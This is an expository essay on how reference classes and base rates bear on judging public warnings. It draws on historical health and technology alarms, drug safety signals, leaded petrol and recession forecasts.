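There is nevertheless good evidence that people judge better when they consult the record of similar cases. In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo described a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. The members' estimates of the time needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo called forecasting from such records the outside view, which "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand" and relies on statistics from similar cases.

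Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found the same optimism on a larger scale in 2002. They compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, and almost nine out of ten cost more than forecast. Rail projects overran by about 45 percent on average. Someone who knew nothing about engineering could have improved most of the rail forecasts by adding a large fixed percentage.

*The Outside View isn't magic*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, explains why comparison with past cases works so well for projects. A planner's estimate can be wrong because it leaves something out or because planners are habitually optimistic. Experience tends to correct the omissions, but the optimism persists, and comparison with past projects exposes it. Projects are also unusually easy to compare, because each has a recorded forecast and result, and a list of them includes the ones that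 went well. A list of past panics usually has none of these advantages.

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long dispute about how far the method reaches beyond such cases, as part of an argument over how advanced AI might change the world. Hanson classed AI's arrival with the beginnings of farming and industry, each of which had greatly sped up economic growth, so a transformation looked like the next in a series. A contributor to LessWrong preferred to class it with beliefs in a coming new world, which had always failed, and this made the transformation look like a delusion.

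Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) used the term "reference class tennis" for exchanges in which each side answers the other's reference class with a different one. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view when a new case is very similar to the old ones, as with one more student essay or one more commute. In other cases, he thought people were drawing analogies and calling them the outside view to end the discussion, which would be justified only if they had something like replicated experiments directly on the question. Defenders of the outside view answered that reasoning from the details fails even more often, and that nearly everybody thinks their own case is special. That is a good reason to look for a suitable reference class, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two bad ones.

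Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view". Kokotajlo had heard it used for extrapolating trends, deferring to crowds, distrusting anything that sounded weird, and adjusting an estimate to correct for a bias. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he thought the others borrowed prestige from forecasting research. A reviewer on the same site replied that the broad term was still useful and that people should ask each other what they meant. Kokotajlo called that sensible but still recommended giving up the phrase. In his terms, the coffee argument is an analogy, or perhaps a bias correction of unstated size. Both have some value, but they lack a record like Flyvbjerg's.

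### Classes defined by a cause

The argument for dismissing a new warning is stronger when the past cases it relies on share something that would make people give a warning whether or not there was a danger. One of Alexander's readers proposed a rule of this kind, which is to distrust threats talked up by people who gain from being believed. Garland calls the mass media the prime beneficiaries of moral panics, and mentions record producers who tried to provoke one about Ecstasy at raves for the publicity. Orben adds that politicians get headlines and psychologists get funding.

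To see how much a motive matters, suppose 20 of every 100 dams are unsafe. An inspector with nothing to gain warns about 16 of the unsafe dams and 8 of the safe ones, so two-thirds of her warnings are true. A contractor who sells repairs warns about 18 of the unsafe dams and 64 of the safe ones, so only 22 percent of his are true. Warnings from people who stand to gain are an informative class because we can identify them before we know how they turned out, and we know why so many are false.

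Yet the contractor's warning should leave us about where we started. If we thought the dam had a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, we might now think 22 percent. His motive is a reason to disregard his warning, but people often mistake it for a reason to believe that the dam is sound. Anyone who would have inspected the dam without the warning should still inspect it.

Newspapers profit from reporting real dangers as well as imaginary ones, so a class of "warnings that sold newspapers" would include nearly every warning anyone remembers. If we discount warnings because someone profits from them, we should also discount a manufacturer's reassurances about its product, since it usually stands to gain from them. A profit motive is most useful as a reason for doubt when everyone giving the warning profits from it, and it loses most of its force once someone with no stake has checked and agreed.

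### Social media and teenagers' mental health

The warning that social media damages teenagers' mental health fits at least four classes of past cases. Nobody has measured a rate for any of them, so the verdicts in the table are rough impressions.

| Reference class | Past members | Verdict on the new warning | Weakness of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears about children's new pastimes | Novels, radio, comic books, television | Probably exaggerated | Most lists collect these cases as examples of panic |
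| Warnings about habit-forming products that appeal to the young | Cigarettes, alcohol, gambling | Probably true | These products come to mind because they are harmful |
| Surveys linking a common habit to an illness | Smoking and lung cancer; coffee and pancreatic cancer | Open, since the first link held up and the second did not | Surveys vary greatly in quality |
| Warnings from people who gain by alarm | Political campaigns against comic books | Little change from one's earlier opinion | Researchers with no such stake share the worry, and the companies gain from calm |

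Each of the four classes is based on a real feature of the case. Under Reichenbach's rule we would combine them, but there may be no past warning that belongs to all four. The verdict also depends on which warning we mean. Social media could harm some vulnerable teenagers without having caused the rise in teenage depression, so a sceptic who refutes the second claim has not refuted the first.

The direct evidence is still in dispute. The online magazine Future popularized Orben's early results with a comparison from Scientific American that technology use accounted for less than half a percent of how teenagers felt, nearly the same as eating potatoes. But a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few children, and Orben herself criticizes studies that treat all children alike. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten.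 They found that when a child's social media use rose, symptoms of depression tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. In research reported in January 2026, a University of Manchester team followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year. Despite the disagreement, Australia has required the main platforms since December 2025 to keep children under 16 from holding accounts.

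With evidence this mixed, a reader's conclusion depends heavily on which past cases they compare the warning to. One reader, thinking of radio and comics, might give the warning a 10 percent chance of being true, while another, thinking of cigarettes, gives it 60 percent. If both decide that the new studies are one and a half times as likely to turn out this way if the warning is true as if it is false, they move to only 14 and 69 percent. The choice of past cases would hardly matter if the evidence were much stronger. If the results were 30 times as likely, the two readers would reach 77 and 98 percent.

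## How often have public alarms about technology and health proved right?

Researchers have tried at least three times to count how many public alarms about technology and health proved right, and their answers range from none to more than half. The three studies cover much the same period, and all include DDT and fluoridated water. But each selected its cases differently and used a different test for calling an alarm false.

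### Mazur's 31 alarms

For his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 health alarms from 1948 to 1971 to find out whether anyone could tell early on how seriously to take a new warning. The alarms concerned such things as nuclear weapons tests, birth control pills and the sweetener cyclamate, and came from a collection of public controversies over technology that Edward Lawless published in 1977. Mazur chose old cases because scientists had had 30 to 50 years to reach agreement on them, and some verdicts had changed after Lawless wrote. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to a review in the magazine *Resources*, also titled *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

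That makes 58 percent valid, from a small sample. To see how far chance alone could have moved the figure, we can treat the 31 alarms as a random draw from a larger body of similar ones and apply a standard formula, Wilson's interval. With p for the observed share, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

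For 18 out of 31, this gives 41 to 74 percent. A sceptic who guesses that 10 to 40 percent of comparable warnings are true would have to explain why Mazur's are not comparable.

Lawless chose cases because the public had argued about them, whatever the outcome, so he wasn't selecting them to prove that alarms are usually right or usually wrong. However, his sample leaves out warnings that everyone accepted at once, most of which were presumably true, and warnings that nobody took up, most of which were presumably false. We don't know which omission has the larger effect, so 58 percent could be too high or too low for warnings in general. The figure applies to warnings that people fought over, which may be the kind a newspaper reader wants to know about.

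Mazur also looked for features, visible from the start, that separated valid warnings from mistaken ones. Alarms proved true more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more likely to be true when the news was not already full of other health threats.

The amount and kind of news coverage, by contrast, had no relation to whether a warning was true. Warnings that journalists or their sources had pushed hard were "no more or less likely to be valid" than the rest. Heavy publicity therefore had a likelihood ratio of about one, so it was not evidence either way. This finding bears on the panic argument, but 31 cases are too few to establish it firmly. If half of the valid warnings and half of the mistaken ones had received heavy publicity, the true ratio could still be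 anywhere from about a half to two, because there were only 18 warnings in one group and 13 in the other. That range excludes the extreme case in which true warnings look like panics only a ninth as often as false alarms do, but it includes a ratio of two-thirds. Publicity is also only one of the things that make an alarm resemble a panic.

The most famous alarm of the period fits Mazur's markers badly. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) warned of the harm DDT did to wildlife and people, had scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, not from a research institution. Her warning also followed other alarms. According to Resources, her readers remembered a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Mazur derived his markers from the same 31 cases they describe, and anyone who tries enough features on 31 cases will find a few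 that seem to distinguish true alarms from false ones. The markers need to be tested on other alarms before we can rely on them much.

### The 88 alleged overreactions

Other writers have collected only alarms they thought groundless, usually to show that governments regulate too much. To check such claims, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases. Hansen and Tickner revisited the analysis in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written in 2013 for the European Environment Agency. The agency's earlier volume of case studies had covered only ignored warnings. The agency had asked industry for examples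 of needless precaution for that volume, but received none that it thought suitable.

To count as what the researchers called a regulatory false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. On the scale they borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that phrase means a confidence of at least 67 percent. For the evidence they went first to international scientific panels, then to national ones, and to individual journal papers only where no panel had reviewed the question. When experts disagreed, the researchers tended to reject the claim that the alarm was false. Only four of the 88 cases passed. A count of the verdicts in their full list gives these totals:

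| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Vaccines and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Swine flu was the costliest of the four. In January 1976 a strain resembling the deadly one of 1918 infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Some 40 million Americans had been vaccinated when officials halted the programme, after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and the expected epidemic never came. The United States required a warning label on saccharin from 1977 because the sweetener gave rats bladder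 cancer, but scientists later judged the mechanism irrelevant to people. American regulators also delayed approving irradiated food for years after experiments in which animals that ate it had fewer surviving offspring, although later reviews found it safe for consumers.

In the remaining case, Southern corn leaf blight had destroyed much of the American harvest, and in 1971 the Department of Agriculture arranged for extra planting in case it came back. It did, but it caused far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. Hansen and Tickner do not think the officials in these cases were foolish. No one in 1977 could have known that the cancer mechanism was specific to rats, and swine flu might have killed millions if it had returned. An alarm can be reasonable and still prove false, so the number of false alarms doesn't show how often officials judged badly.

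Counting only alarms that led a government to act keeps the total very low. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the original authors withdrew their support for the finding, but in the meantime many British parents had refused the vaccine. Because health agencies kept recommending it, Hansen and Tickner classed this false alarm with others that led to no regulation, such as the fears that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that fluoridated water causes disease. That suits their question of whether precautionary regulation often goes wrong, but it is less useful for judging a new warning, because a government's response doesn't affect whether a danger exists.

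The share of alarms that proved true depends heavily on such choices, even when we count from the same list. If we compare only the 28 real risks with the four accepted false positives, 88 percent of the alarms were true. If we add the 11 unregulated alarms and treat them all as false, the share drops to 65 percent, although at least one of them was true, since the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, did cause serious infections. If all 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be false, the share would drop to 37 percent. Some of those cases already look more likely to be false. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded in 2024, with moderate certainty, that mobile phones do not cause brain cancer.

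The 28 real risks are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but objected that the criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as "real". He argued that Hansen and colleagues had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as proven causes, and had called some risks real because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure. Acid rain shows how much a verdict can depend on the standard. An American government assessment in 1996 found no known damage to most forests but definite damage to certain sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, so Hansen and Tickner called the risk real. Someone who had expected forests to die across the continent could conclude from the same assessment that the danger was far smaller than claimed. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers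 might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they are confident that genuine regulatory false positives would remain few.

Like a list of moral panics, this one contains only alarms that somebody had called groundless. It offers a test of how reliable such accusations are, but not an estimate of the share of all warnings that prove true. Hansen and Tickner attribute 28 of the 88 cases to the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), which covers scares that had drawn wide attention and run their course. They accepted two of the 28 as regulatory false positives, saccharin and food irradiation, and classed six as real risks, including asbestos in schools and the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State. People who cite past scares probably take many of them from lists like the council's. Even if Cox is right about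 several of the six, such a list needs checking before anyone uses it as a record of false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner go too far in the other direction when they conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments neglected. They found few proven false positives among the complaints they examined, but they did not count how many regulations governments had passed, or how many dangers governments had missed, over the same period and by the same rules.

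### Twenty-six parallels to global warming

In *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011), an unpublished paper, the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong used past alarms to predict the outcome of the alarm over man-made global warming. They used a method called structured analogies, in which researchers collect past situations that resemble a new one, score how each turned out, and forecast from the scores. They searched the literature and asked experts with differing views to suggest similar alarms. From 71 suggestions they kept 26 that met three conditions. Each alarm had to be based on forecasts of human catastrophe caused by human effects on the physical environment, have the endorsement of experts, politicians and the media, and come with calls for strong action.

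People could observe these conditions at the time, so the reference class is better defined than most. Green and Armstrong judged that none of the 26 forecasts had been accurate, and that governments had acted in 23 of the cases and done harm in 20. They predicted that the alarm over global warming would turn out the same way.

If the scoring were right and the cases were a fair sample, this would be strong evidence for the coffee argument. If 11 percent of such alarms were true, a run of 26 false ones would happen only about one time in twenty, so 11 percent is a reasonable upper limit. Laplace's rule would give the next alarm of this kind a 1 in 28 chance of being true.

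But the 26 alarms include lead in petrol, asbestos and lung disease, tobacco smoke in the air, and the destruction of the ozone layer by industrial gases. Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) explained the scoring in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, their testimony to a US House committee. A forecast got +1 if it was accurate, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if it had the direction wrong. The scale has no score for a harm that was serious but smaller than forecast. That might excuse a low score for mad cow disease, which killed far fewer people than some had feared, but it's hard to see how it could excuse one for asbestos.

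In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that he liked Green and Armstrong's general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". He had done research on one of their 26 cases, radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Green and Armstrong had scored the forecast that radon causes lung cancer as −1. Read literally, that score means that radon in the home saves lives, which Gelman described as a minority view. He understood radon to cause several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. He also doubted that government policy on radon, which mostly consisted of advising people to test their houses and fix the bad ones, had been harmful.

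Green and Armstrong gave another −1 to the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer. Gelman thought this should be 0, since the consensus was that wiring had no effect. The wiring fear would still be a false alarm after this correction, while radon would become a true warning if its score were corrected. He also thought radon and power lines were weak parallels for global warming, because they could harm only a limited number of people, while warming might flood whole countries. One of his readers pointed out that no alarm had received a +1 and took this as a sign of bias.

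Armstrong and colleagues openly recommended that the government stop funding climate research and repeal every regulation based on global warming. By their own account, they had concluded that the alarm was the product of an "anti-scientific political movement" before they turned to historical parallels. A strong motive doesn't prove that their scores are wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone else score the cases. To their credit, they published the list, called the findings preliminary and invited others to recode the cases.

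If we count an alarm as true when the danger was real, lead in petrol and asbestos clearly qualify. Hansen and Tickner classed five more of the 26 as real risks: acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, lung cancer from other people's smoke, radon, and mercury in fish. That makes seven true warnings out of 26, or 27 percent, with an interval of 14 to 46 percent. There is also a good case for counting several others, such as salmonella in eggs. Mazur's range started at 41 percent, which falls within this interval, so the two counts no longer clearly conflict.

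### Why the counts disagree

Chance can't explain the original gap between Mazur's count and Green's. The two studies contain 57 verdicts, and all 18 "true" verdicts are in Mazur's. If those 18 had been distributed at random among the 57, the probability of this result would have been less than one in a million.

| Study | Where the cases came from | What the study counted | Result | Range allowing for chance |
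|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur | Public controversies of 1948–1971 | Warnings that later science upheld | 18 of 31 | 41–74% |
| Hansen and colleagues | Alarms that critics had called groundless | Government action against a risk that proved absent | 4 of 88 | 2–11% |
| Green | Suggested parallels to global warming | Forecasts that the authors scored as accurate | 0 of 26 | 0–11% |

The last column accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. It assumes that the cases were a random sample and that every verdict was correct, neither of which is true of any of the three. The figures for Hansen and colleagues and for Green are similar, but the first suggests that needless regulation is rare, while the second suggests that accurate alarms are rare.

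The three studies are also not independent. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as a source for seven of their 88 alleged false positives. They confirmed none of the seven as false positives, and they classed two, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks. They left the cranberry scare of 1959 among the unsettled cases, although it appears in Resources as a plain false alarm. Adding the three totals would therefore count some alarms twice, and could count the same alarm once as true and once as false.

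As with the coffee panic, the tally of alarms that proved right depends on whether we count the warnings about DDT as one alarm or several. Green and Armstrong scored the warning that DDT causes cancer in people, and called it false because nobody had found harm to humans. Hansen and Tickner listed DDT, with malaria, as a real risk. Carson had warned about wildlife as well as people, and a reader thinking of the birds would call her right without considering cancer. The cancer verdict has also shifted since Green and Armstrong wrote, because in 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans.

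### A quarrel among epidemiologists

Scientists have had a similar argument about their own work. In 2008 Paolo Boffetta and five colleagues argued that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, is especially prone to false positives, and that researchers make the problem worse by exaggerating new findings. Their examples included reports that linked coffee to pancreatic cancer and DDT to breast cancer. Blair, Saracci and colleagues replied in *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* (2009) that a few selected examples cannot show that most of the field's errors are false positives.

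Blair and colleagues also gave a reason to expect errors in the other direction. Researchers often have to guess who was exposed to a hazard, and random mistakes in those guesses usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose that a fifth of a workforce has been exposed to something that raises the risk of lung cancer by 50 percent, and that the researchers classify 80 percent of the exposed workers and 80 percent of the unexposed ones correctly. Of every 100 workers, they will label 32 as exposed, but 16 of those will be unexposed workers at normal risk, and the comparison group will include four exposed workers. The apparent increase in risk shrinks from 50 percent to about 20 percent, which is small enough that researchers could dismiss it as noise.

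False positives are also easier to detect. A surprising positive result attracts other researchers, who soon discover if it was wrong, as they did with coffee and pancreatic cancer. A study that wrongly finds no danger may never prompt anyone to repeat it. If so, even a carefully compiled list of known scientific errors will contain too many false alarms relative to missed dangers.

To assess the charge of hype, Blair and colleagues compared the language of the papers that Boffetta's group had criticised with that of papers by the group's own members, and found no difference. One member had co-written a study linking the chemical acrylonitrile to lung cancer, an association the group had cited as an example of a hyped false positive.

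This was a good reply to a weak argument, but it doesn't give a rate either. Blair and colleagues suggest that if false positives were so common, their critics could easily have named many more. That is not very persuasive, because a short list in one article doesn't show that a longer one would be hard to compile. They are more useful on what to count, noting that they knew of no case in which the World Health Organization's cancer agency had declared something a cause of cancer in humans based on a single study. Single studies could therefore be wrong quite often while the agency's warnings were mostly right. A reader who meets a new health warning needs to know whether it comes from a single study or from a body like the agency.

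### Drug safety reports

Warnings about medicines are recorded more routinely. Doctors, patients and researchers report suspected side effects, and regulators decide which of the resulting "signals" to investigate. A signal is information suggesting that a drug may have an unrecognised harmful effect, or a new aspect of a known one. Most of these warnings stay among specialists rather than becoming public alarms, but each has a date, a specific claim and, sometimes, an official outcome.

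Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, took all 52 first reports of suspected reactions that he found in four leading medical journals from 1963 and checked what had become of them 18 years later. The five that came from deliberate investigations all held up reasonably well. The other 47 were essentially anecdotes about patients, though 14 of those concerned reactions that were unlikely to be mistaken, such as immediate ones. Later writers have cited the study as showing that more than half of the suspicions proved correct. Its design suits the question well because Venning started with all the warnings in a fixed set of journals and then looked for the outcomes.

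Attempts to do the same with newer reports have run into a different problem, because most suspicions are never confirmed or refuted. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) examined 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs, which researchers had identified by searching databases for reactions reported unusually often with a particular drug. It found no study confirming any of the 56 and only one contradicting a suspicion, so the share of true warnings could be anything from zero to 98 percent. Earlier research by Loke and colleagues on 63 published case reports found that, almost six years after publication, nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies had supported three.

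Counting "unconfirmed" as "false" would give these records an almost meaningless score of 0 out of 56, as low as Green's. The same mistake is easy to make with public alarms that faded from the news before anyone investigated them.

Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, examined the 300 signals that the European Medicines Agency's safety committee assessed between September 2012 and May 2016. They excluded 128, mostly because the agency had moved the question to another procedure. Of the remaining 172, 101 led to a change in the drug's official product information, or 59 percent, with an interval of 51 to 66 percent. The other 71 ended with no special action. The exclusions create more uncertainty than chance does. Twenty of the 128 excluded signals had led to some other regulatory action.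 If we count those as upheld, the share for all 300 signals is between 40 percent, if none of the other excluded signals led to action, and 76 percent, if they all did.

Because Insani and colleagues recorded the features of both groups, we can calculate likelihood ratios of the kind that the panic argument lacks.

| Feature of the signal | Among the 101 that changed the product information | Among the 71 that ended without action | Likelihood ratio |
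|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more kinds of evidence | 18% | 3% | 6.3 |
| A plausible mechanism | 73% | 39% | 1.9 |
| A serious reaction | 94% | 85% | 1.1 |
| An unusually high number of reports | 40% | 44% | 0.9 |

Support from several kinds of evidence, such as patient reports together with clinical trials and animal experiments, was the best sign that a signal would prove right. The figure of 6.3 is uncertain because only 20 signals had that much support, but 18 of them led to a change. An unusually large number of reports made almost no difference, much as Mazur found that the volume of news coverage made none. The number of reports may have mattered little partly because a drug with few of them would have needed other evidence to reach the committee.

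Adding a reaction to the product information doesn't prove that the drug causes it. The committee may have looked for a plausible mechanism when it decided, in which case the table partly reflects how the committee makes decisions. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* (2012), a review, notes that there is no generally accepted standard for telling a true signal from a false positive. American law lets the regulator add a warning on "reasonable evidence" of a causal link, but doesn't specify how much evidence that is. The outcomes can also be hard to trace. *Identifying regulatory outcomes of Non-interventional Post-Authorisation Safety Studies* (2025) covers 39 European safety studies with a published outcome. Nine led to changes in the product information or leaflet, and for 15 the regulator described the balance of benefit and risk as unchanged. However, 26 had at least one outcome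 too vague to classify.

Even in a random sample, the share of products that attract a warning depends on where one looks for warnings. *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources* (2025) reports on 30 randomly chosen hip and knee implants. Journal articles had raised safety concerns about eight of them (about a quarter), and national registries, which track how often implants fail, had flagged 18 (60 percent). Only six implants were on both lists.

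There are many warnings to sample. *Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS* (2026) describes a search of the reports that American regulators received during 2025. The search flagged 82,565 pairings of a product with a suspected reaction. About 42 percent of them stood out in only one quarter of the year, and 23 percent stood out in all four. Persistence might be a good marker of real harm, or it might only reflect a steady habit of reporting, and we can't determine which by counting flags. Investigating a random hundred of the pairings until each was confirmed or ruled out would give the share that are real to within about ten percentage points.

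## How often were real dangers ignored?

Mazur's count starts from warnings, so it can't include dangers that nobody mentioned. To learn how often people neglect real dangers, we have to start from the dangers and look back for warnings. We would then need to separate the dangers where people ignored a warning from those where nobody gave one, because the two have different implications for the next warning.

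Finding more true warnings that were ignored raises the share of known warnings that were true. If historians know of 100 warnings, 30 of them true, and then find ten more true ones that officials had filed and forgotten, the share rises from 30 to about 36 percent. Finding more dangers that nobody had warned about would not change the share.

Dangers that nobody warned about matter more to someone who has heard no warning than to someone who has heard one. Suppose one new chemical in ten is dangerous, and nobody ever raises an alarm about a safe one. If researchers would detect nine in ten of the dangerous chemicals within a decade, ten years without a warning reduce the chance that a given chemical is dangerous from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If they would detect only two in ten, the same ten years reduce it only to 8 percent. A long list of dangers that nobody warned about is therefore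 a reason to be only slightly reassured by the absence of a warning.

### A collection of late lessons

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), a report for the European Environment Agency, is the best-known collection of neglected dangers. Its 14 case studies include asbestos, X-rays, mad cow disease and the collapse of fisheries. The editors chose well-known hazards whose science was by then clear enough to judge how governments had handled them. They asked an expert on each to find the first credible scientific warning and describe what the authorities did next. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the report's closing analysis, effective action often took decades and in some cases more than a century. The first clear warning about asbestos, for example, came in 1898.

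The editors also looked for needless precautions. The European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* reports that they invited industry to submit examples but received no suitable ones. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a news report on the launch, mentions the Y2K bug and the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea as candidates for later study.

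In a review that shares the book's title, *Late lessons from early warnings*, Maynard called the failed search "very odd" and asked how anyone could tell that a precaution had been unnecessary. Some drugs that companies abandoned after worrying laboratory tests may have been harmless, but nobody will ever know. Maynard goes a little too far, since later research cleared saccharin, one of Hansen and Tickner's four confirmed cases. But researchers rarely keep studying a product after it has been dropped, so needless precautions are probably harder to find than neglected dangers.

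A collection of cases chosen because warnings were ignored cannot show how often that happens. Calculating a rate would also require the true warnings that authorities heeded, which the editors were not trying to collect. One of their cases also fits badly, because the authorities did act. As Maynard points out, the European Union banned growth hormones in livestock against the advice of its own scientific committee.

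Hindsight also skews the selection of cases. Someone who starts with a hazard now known to be deadly and searches the archives will often find an early warning about it. The archives may also contain equally good warnings about things that proved harmless, but a search that starts from known hazards would miss them. The editors asked for the cases to be judged by the spirit of the times, which makes the verdicts on officials fairer but doesn't add the missing warnings.

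The collection also mixes ignored warnings with surprises. Its preface says that asbestos and the damage chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer took people by surprise, then dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898. The description suits CFCs better, because hardly anybody had imagined an ozone hole before 1974, when scientists proposed how these gases could destroy ozone. The harm that the synthetic hormone DES did to the children of women who took it was also a complete surprise.

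What the editors call "institutional ignorance" falls between these. Somebody has the relevant information, but the decision-makers do not. If an engineer's report on the cracked dam sits unread in a drawer, the officials are as surprised as if nobody had written it. But the report still counts as a true warning in a base rate.

### Leaded petrol

Alexander lists lead in petrol among the things people worried about too little, but it had prominent critics from the start. Needleman and Gee tell the story in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, in the agency's second volume of case studies. Needleman was also a participant, since his research on children's intelligence later became part of the case against lead.

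In the early 1920s General Motors found that an additive called tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets, and called this a serious menace to public health. The Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, its chief chemist, replied that it had, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, although the company had no experimental data.

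In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and 35 others had severe neurological symptoms. Newspapers printed pictures of men being taken away in straitjackets, with headlines such as "Mad gas claims third victim". This true warning must have looked a lot like a panic. The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that it said showed no risk to the public. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, had the right to approve the findings before publication.

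In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that any poisonings should have come to light in the 27 months the public had been using the fuel. But a poison that builds up slowly might well cause nothing noticeable in that time.

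Ethyl suspended sales of its lead additive for petrol while a committee of scientists investigated. In a seven-month study of 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers, the committee found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure might still cause harm, and urged the Public Health Service to continue the research. The Service never did, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors funded all the studies of the additive. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as unsafe. With so little independent research, the lack of further warnings in those decades was almost no evidence of safety.

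In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors, while industry scientists had been treating the typical level as natural. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The US Environmental Protection Agency proposed lead limits on health grounds in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly. The agency issued its final rules in 1973, and an appeal court upheld them in 1976.

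The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995. Between 1976 and 2000, the average level of lead in American children's blood fell by about 85 percent. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Anyone making a list of false alarms in 1940 could reasonably have included this one, since an official committee had cleared the fuel and no epidemic had followed. Mazur waited at least 30 years before judging the alarms he studied, but the industry's view still prevailed 30 years after the Washington conference.

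### Recessions

Economic forecasts avoid much of this difficulty because statisticians record recessions whether or not anyone predicted them. According to an old joke, economists have predicted nine of the last five recessions. The economist Paul Samuelson made the original remark in 1966 about falls in the stock market, not about economists. If the nine predictions included all five recessions, the forecasters in the joke would have an excellent record, because they missed no recessions and 56 percent of their warnings were right.

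Economists' forecasts tend to miss recessions rather than raise false alarms. In 2001 Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that, across 63 countries, the average private forecast had predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year ahead. It had still missed two-thirds of them by April of the year in which they happened. In a larger study published in 2018, Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Loungani counted 153 recessions, meaning years in which a country's output fell, between 1992 and 2014. By April of the preceding year, the average private forecast had predicted five of them, or about 3 percent. Forecasts from official bodies were almost identical.

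It is hard to believe that false alarms outnumbered the 148 misses. The sample covers 63 countries over 23 years, so it contains at most 1,296 country-years without a recession. To produce 149 false alarms, forecasters would have had to predict a fall in output before at least 11 percent of those country-years. They would then have been more than three times as likely to predict a fall before a year without a recession as before a year with one.

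Even so, how much to trust a recession forecast depends on how many false alarms came with the five correct forecasts, not on how many recessions forecasters missed.

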